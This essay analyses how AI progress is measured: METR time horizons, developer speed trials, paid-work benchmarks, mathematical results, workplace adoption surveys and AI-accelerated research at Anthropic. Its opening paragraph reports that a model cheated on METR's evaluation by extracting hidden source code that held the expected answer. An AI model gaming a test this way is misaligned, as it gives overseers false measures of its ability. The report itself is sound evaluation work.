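Cheating has become a second difficulty. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes means the horizon partly measures skill at finding flaws in the test.

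### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

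If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limits that includes this problem. Since most of the long tasks have only estimated times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

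Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons within that range thus required little extra ability. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the effect can't explain the fast doublings since models passed an hour. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, and measuring in hours doesn't solve that problem.

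### Whose hours, and which work

A 27-hour task is one that would take a capable outsider 27 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the professionals who attempt them start with no knowledge of the project, while most employees know their employer's code and customers well. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small number of fixes to METR's own software. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 27-hour task would take an experienced insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

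The kind of work matters even more. In its list of limits, METR reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messier, such as conditions that change during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But success on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, so there was little sign that progress was confined to tidy tasks, at least among tasks that a computer could still score.

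Data from inside AI companies now offer a more direct check. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), on how its agents perform on work that employees actually give them. The agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The two announcements are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take people several days while failing most of them.

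The results varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models. Employees also choose what to delegate. If they keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong, the success rate on all their work would be lower than 46%.

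Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives the best model of 1 September an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes.

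Much of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The horizons are also inferred from an index, which adds uncertainty, and they are measured in an outsider's hours, while the task lengths they are compared with are presumably in an employee's. Adjusting for this difference with METR's factor of 5 to 18 reduces OpenAI's ratio from 33 to roughly 2 to 7. At 50% success there may be no conflict, because 27 hours for an outsider converts to about the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time.

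The remaining disagreement is about reliability. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, OpenAI's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, while METR's was a fifth. Agents fail at short real tasks more often than METR's curve would predict. They may lack information that a colleague would have, or some of the tasks may be impossible. METR made sure that a person had completed every task in its first set, but nobody does that for requests at work. If one in eight real tasks were impossible as set, a curve with METR's slope would give about the tenfold ratio in OpenAI's data. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument.

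### METR's trials with developers

A model can also be useful on tasks it couldn't finish alone. But if checking its work takes longer than doing the task yourself, it is useless even on tasks it could finish. METR tested this in early 2025 by timing 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks they chose from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

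The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. One participant's blog, domenic.me, gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 40% longer. This is the best evidence available against relying on programmers' own impressions of how much AI helps them. It also shows that a model can get a respectable benchmark result without helping at work, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 50 minutes but didn't speed these developers up.

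The study is out of date as a measure of AI because the models it tested are almost two years old. The developers were also experts in their own projects, where an assistant helps least.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time returning developers took by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) and the time new developers took by −4% (interval −15% to +9%), and both intervals include zero.

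By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made METR's experiment less reliable. Some refused to take part. jasonmoon-dev.pages.dev (2026), a developer's blog, reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up.

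Developers had also held back tasks in METR's first trial, though on a smaller scale. A participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that important or daunting tasks seemed too risky to submit, because random assignment might forbid using AI on them. The 19% slowdown measured in that trial may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole.

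METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase", in a passage quoted by Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Developers' refusal to give up the tools is stronger evidence that they value them than that they work faster with them. The first group was very wrong about its speed, and someone might prefer working with AI because it is less tiring.

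### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks compare AI's work with work that people were paid to do. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a spreadsheet, and did the tasks themselves. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared their work with a model's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

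The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, appeared soon afterwards and had a very different result. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* equates this standard with work that a paying client would accept. The best agent at launch met it on six projects, or 2.5%.

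In the same autumn, AI matched professionals on nearly half of the paid work in GDPval and one in 40 projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results could be right, because the two test different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. Many Remote Labor Index projects need 3D models, drawings, sound or video, and an agent has to look or listen to catch mistakes.

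The projects are also bigger, averaging about 25 hours of work and $600 each, for a total of more than 6,000 hours and $144,000. An agent that does nine parts out of ten well may still deliver something no client would pay for. If a project had ten parts and an agent independently got each one right 83% of the time, it would complete only about 16% of projects. The same agent could therefore look excellent on a test of single documents and poor on a test of whole projects.

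The scores have since risen. The Decoder reports results from July 2026:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, because chance would seldom produce a gap of 19 projects. These results also allow a rough test of whether benchmark scores predict paid work. Newer and generally stronger Claude models did better, as expected from other benchmarks. But GPT-5.5 completed fewer than half as many projects as Fable 5, although GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the ECI. Unless GPT-5.5 Pro is much better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of work, a buyer who treated Pro and Fable 5 as nearly equal would have been badly misled.

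Time horizons predict the level even less well. METR's curve implies that Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, should complete about 35% of 25-hour tasks, but it completed 4% of these projects. The comparison is crude, since the projects vary in length and the curve describes software tasks. But anyone who takes "12 hours" to describe work in general is making the same crude comparison.

Even a high score on these tests wouldn't mean that AI could replace the people who do the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, and they expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But in each benchmark, someone has already turned the job into a clear assignment with the right files attached. A freelance designer also has to find the client, work out what the client wants and adapt if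 the client changes their mind halfway through.

### Mathematical discoveries

Open problems in mathematics avoid several of these difficulties. They have no answer key that could be wrong or that a model could have memorised, and there is no top score because mathematicians always have harder problems. When a proof-checking program accepts a proof, the grading is about as reliable as it can be.

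AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to solve a basic problem in logic. Anthropic published its own refutation, using a main algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

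One such result is enough to show that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, because the claim is only about what the best systems can do. Saturated benchmarks cannot show this, however many there are, because people could already answer all their questions.

The proofs don't show how often AI systems succeed, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom list the ones they tried and failed to solve. Five solved problems would be a 50% success rate if the system tried ten, but 0.5% if it tried a thousand. Estimating the rate requires fixing the list of problems before the attempts begin and then reporting every outcome, as one can with Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems.

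These results also don't show what an ordinary user can expect. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined computing time was about 100 years. For some of the results, companies used internal models that their customers couldn't use.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a discovery is the AI's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but a system that starts from a promising method has done less than one that finds the method itself. Contamination can still occur through ideas, even if the system never saw the answer.

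### Work that a computer can't grade

The measures on which AI progress has sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR notes in its list of limits that developers can train on any task that a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating how well AI does real work, test designers would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

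There is some direct evidence that benchmarks overestimate how well AI does real work. METR found that agents succeeded much less often when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In another comparison, software project maintainers rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for reasons such as poor code quality.

METR's November update includes tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

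Models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated the best models' designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Oddly, designs at that level were still of no use to anyone, so the bar may be lower than what METR's researchers need for their own work. Two ratings by a small group of colleagues are also too few to calculate a growth rate, so nobody can say whether judgement is improving as fast as the time horizon or a tenth as fast.

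Gains on checkable tasks are a good guide to work with a clear specification and a dependable test, such as making a program faster or proving a theorem. A model that doubles its time horizon has very likely become more useful for such work. These gains are a poor guide to how much of an occupation AI can take over, and predictions based on them are likely to be too high where the worker needs to know the organisation, where success takes months to become apparent, or where one failure in five is too many. Choosing which research project to start has all three features. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

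## Whether adoption follows capability

A mediocre model may have hundreds of millions of users while one that is good at real work has few. Two simple ways to check how closely adoption follows capability are to compare several products on the same date and to compare the trends in adoption and capability over time.

### Four products in late 2026

Of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Muse, ChatGPT is the most used, since it has more weekly users than Gemini has monthly users. Claude is a long way behind both. Its app had less than a tenth of ChatGPT's daily users around the start of March, and its growth in the spring is unlikely to have closed that gap. Muse is probably fourth, but it could be ahead of Claude in North America if most of the 10 million people who set up accounts kept using them.

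The order by capability looks different. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI on 1 September, with GPT-5.5 Pro second. In November the newer Fable 5.2 led Arena's leaderboards for agents and for building websites, while Gemini 4 Carbon led the one for everyday chat. Claude is the clearest mismatch, near the top in capability but third or fourth in use. ChatGPT is first in use and perhaps second in capability, though GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the ECI, well within the margin of error. Gemini's place depends on which ranking is used. Muse is the hardest to place because an agent's results depend on the software around its model as well as on the model itself.

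Four products are too few to measure how closely the two orders agree. Suppose the right order by capability is Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Muse, and the right order by use is ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Muse. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With $d$ as the difference between a product's two ranks and $n$ as the number of products, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4 .$$

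If ChatGPT's model is slightly better than Claude's, $\rho$ rises to 0.8. If Muse has more users than Claude, $\rho$ falls to −0.2. Either could easily be true. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24.

The products also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of capability. ChatGPT had a head start, Gemini comes with Android phones, and Muse was only a few weeks old when Meta announced its accounts. Many people also use a free version rather than the model in the ranking.

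### What the workplace surveys count

Workplace surveys avoid some of these problems because they cover all AI products together. Their results vary widely, mostly because their respondents and questions differ.

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all US businesses with employees except farms (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026). It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers about every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). In the round that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

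Gallup, a polling company, surveys employees instead. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a separate study by Gallup and two other organisations, which adds a figure for weekly use.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people around the world about the organisations they work for. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results, including whether AI has contributed anything to EBIT (profit before interest and tax). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

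| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees, except farms | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup and partners | US employees | Use AI at least weekly | 28% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey | People answering for their organisations, worldwide | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
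| McKinsey | The same people | AI has had at least some effect on EBIT | 37% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |

Surveys have found AI adoption rates of both 16% and 90%, so someone can make adoption look marginal or nearly universal by choosing which figure to cite.

Business size explains part of the difference between the Census Bureau's figure and the others. The Bureau counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with thousands, and small businesses use AI less. In the October data that Willison charted, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Workers can also use private chatbot accounts without the person who fills in the survey knowing. McKinsey's respondents include many people from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and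 people interested in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The 37% is also a share of respondents rather than of companies.

Changing the wording of a survey question can nearly double measured AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the share jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function. A chart that joined the two series would misrepresent the change in wording as a surge in adoption.

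### Setting the trends side by side

Since the rewording, the Census figure has risen by 42% in about ten and a half months, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6%. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues report, it would grow more than sevenfold over the same period.

The comparison can't show that adoption is falling far behind capability. A share can't exceed 100%, so a share of 17.3% can't grow sevenfold, which would take it to 121%. The Census figure also doesn't measure how much each business uses AI. A firm that went from one query a fortnight to using AI for half its paperwork would count once at both dates. And if capability and adoption are both rising, they will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

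McKinsey's profit figure is more informative, because it had plenty of room to rise and didn't. The share of respondents who see any effect on EBIT was about the same in 2025 and 2026, while models improved a great deal. The share who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and call its effect significant was also flat, at about 6%, which is evidence against a growth in effects that a yes-or-no question would miss. However, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive.

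Executives and businesses have also reported small effects on jobs. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. When the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok presents these as shares of all firms, but they probably cover only firms that use AI, because two years earlier 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% were using AI.

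Light use would explain much of this. The executives surveyed spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with AI. If it doubled their speed during that time, they would gain 1.5 hours of work, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, which few managers could detect in a company's accounts. Both surveys also date from early 2026, before the strongest current models. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected a 0.5% rise.

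### What comes between ability and use

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including the fees that AI companies charge for the text a model processes, had limited their use of AI. As the best models take on longer tasks, they process more text per task, which raises the fees, so a company may use a more capable model less than a weaker one.

For the public, default placement and habit probably matter more than price, since the leading chatbots have free versions. Gemini is already on many people's phones. Apptopia found that only one in five AI users has several apps, so a better assistant usually has to replace one people are used to. Many people can't easily tell which model is better, especially if they mostly ask for help with emails.

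Trust in a system depends on how it performs in use, which may be much worse than in tests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Hospitals may therefore have good reason to be slow to adopt the next such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails invention by decades.

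Regulation can further delay use or forbid it. For example, a model may be able to give sound legal advice in a place where only licensed lawyers are allowed to give it.

Getting a large benefit from AI often requires reorganising the work. Kemp reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. They do the same job with some steps made quicker. If a report still waits a week for approval, the company gains little from a faster first draft. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies with the largest profit effects had redesigned whole workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. This fits the idea that reorganising increases the benefit, but well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money.

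### Users help pay for the next model

Adoption also affects capability. Todd's spring 2026 post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which is used to make better models, and those models bring in more revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

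The number of users matters less in this cycle than what they pay. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, although Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT. Investors can also pay for computing power years before customers do.

Users also supply conversations, which a company can train on unless the user has opted out, and which can show it where its model fails. How much this improves models is unclear. Training on Arena's data raised a model's score on Arena-style questions without helping much elsewhere, and many more requests to rewrite emails may not improve a model's mathematics much.

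These effects make a correlation between use and ability harder to interpret. Even if the most popular product had the best model, its popularity could have come first and brought in the money to improve the model.

### Human change as the limit

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to their argument in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society.

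Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. A standard formula from computing shows how much this matters. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of a process $k$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k} .$$

Suppose discovery takes 30% of the time needed to bring a drug to patients (an invented figure). If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.37 times as fast. Making discovery a thousand times as fast raises that only to 1.43. After a certain point, a better model hardly speeds up the process unless someone also shortens clinical trials.

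Kapoor and colleagues think such bottlenecks can change and are sometimes harmful. They criticise people who cite clinical trials as a bottleneck without asking whether computer simulation or different rules could make testing faster. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. So their view predicts slow effects by default, and faster ones where institutions change.

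They also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

### Progress inside one company

A different view is that capability could advance rapidly with very little public adoption, because the users who matter most are the AI companies' own researchers. If AI makes them faster, they build better AI sooner, which makes them faster still. The best evidence for this is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

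METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurement behind this estimate. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

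METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

If that is right, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. For the total to double while computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

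$$\text{pace of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times K} ,$$

so tripling the pace without more experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

The uncertainty grows with each step. Replacing 2 with METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3, gives about 2.6 and 25 times the labour under the same assumptions, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR's first trial with programmers showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

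The public would hardly notice progress in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and app-store rankings and user numbers don't cover those.

The assessment has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and different ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear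 answers, so the gains may not carry over to messier work.

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's, so the company is not an example of progress without customers. The assessment shows that a company's own use of AI can speed up its research, but it doesn't show that the company could sustain that pace if nobody bought the results.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. METR measured how fast models improve, while Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with how fast AI changes everything else. On AI research itself, both find that AI can't yet do the most important work alone. METR argues that it doesn't have to, because a tool that can't write a good paper may still save its user weeks of programming. They disagree mainly about what happens next. If choosing what to research is the kind of open-ended work that AI stays bad at, human researchers will become the bottleneck.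 METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration over the coming year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

### When adoption is the right measure

For some claims, adoption is what one should measure, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute.

Accidental harm depends on how much a system is used as well as how reliable it is. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses and people use it a million times a day, which makes 100 failures a day. If a model ten times as reliable is used 50 million times a day, there are 500 failures a day, five times as many. The harm also depends on where the system is used. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming part of the core operation of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.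 The number of chatbot users doesn't measure this exposure, because a single system in a power grid can affect millions of people who have never used a chatbot.

Market power also depends more on customers than on test scores. One company can have most of the users even when several companies have nearly equal models. A regulator judging whether that company could raise prices or shut out rivals would look at its share of use and revenue and how easily customers can switch.

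Economic effects depend on how many hours of work involve AI and how much it helps in each. Surveys of use can help measure this, but comparing users with non-users can mislead. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work are more likely to have had good jobs already, so some of their advantage does not come from AI.

The risk of deliberate misuse depends on what a model can do and who can get hold of it, not on how many people use it. An attacker needs access to only one sufficiently capable model, so a system with a few hundred users could do more damage than one with a billion.
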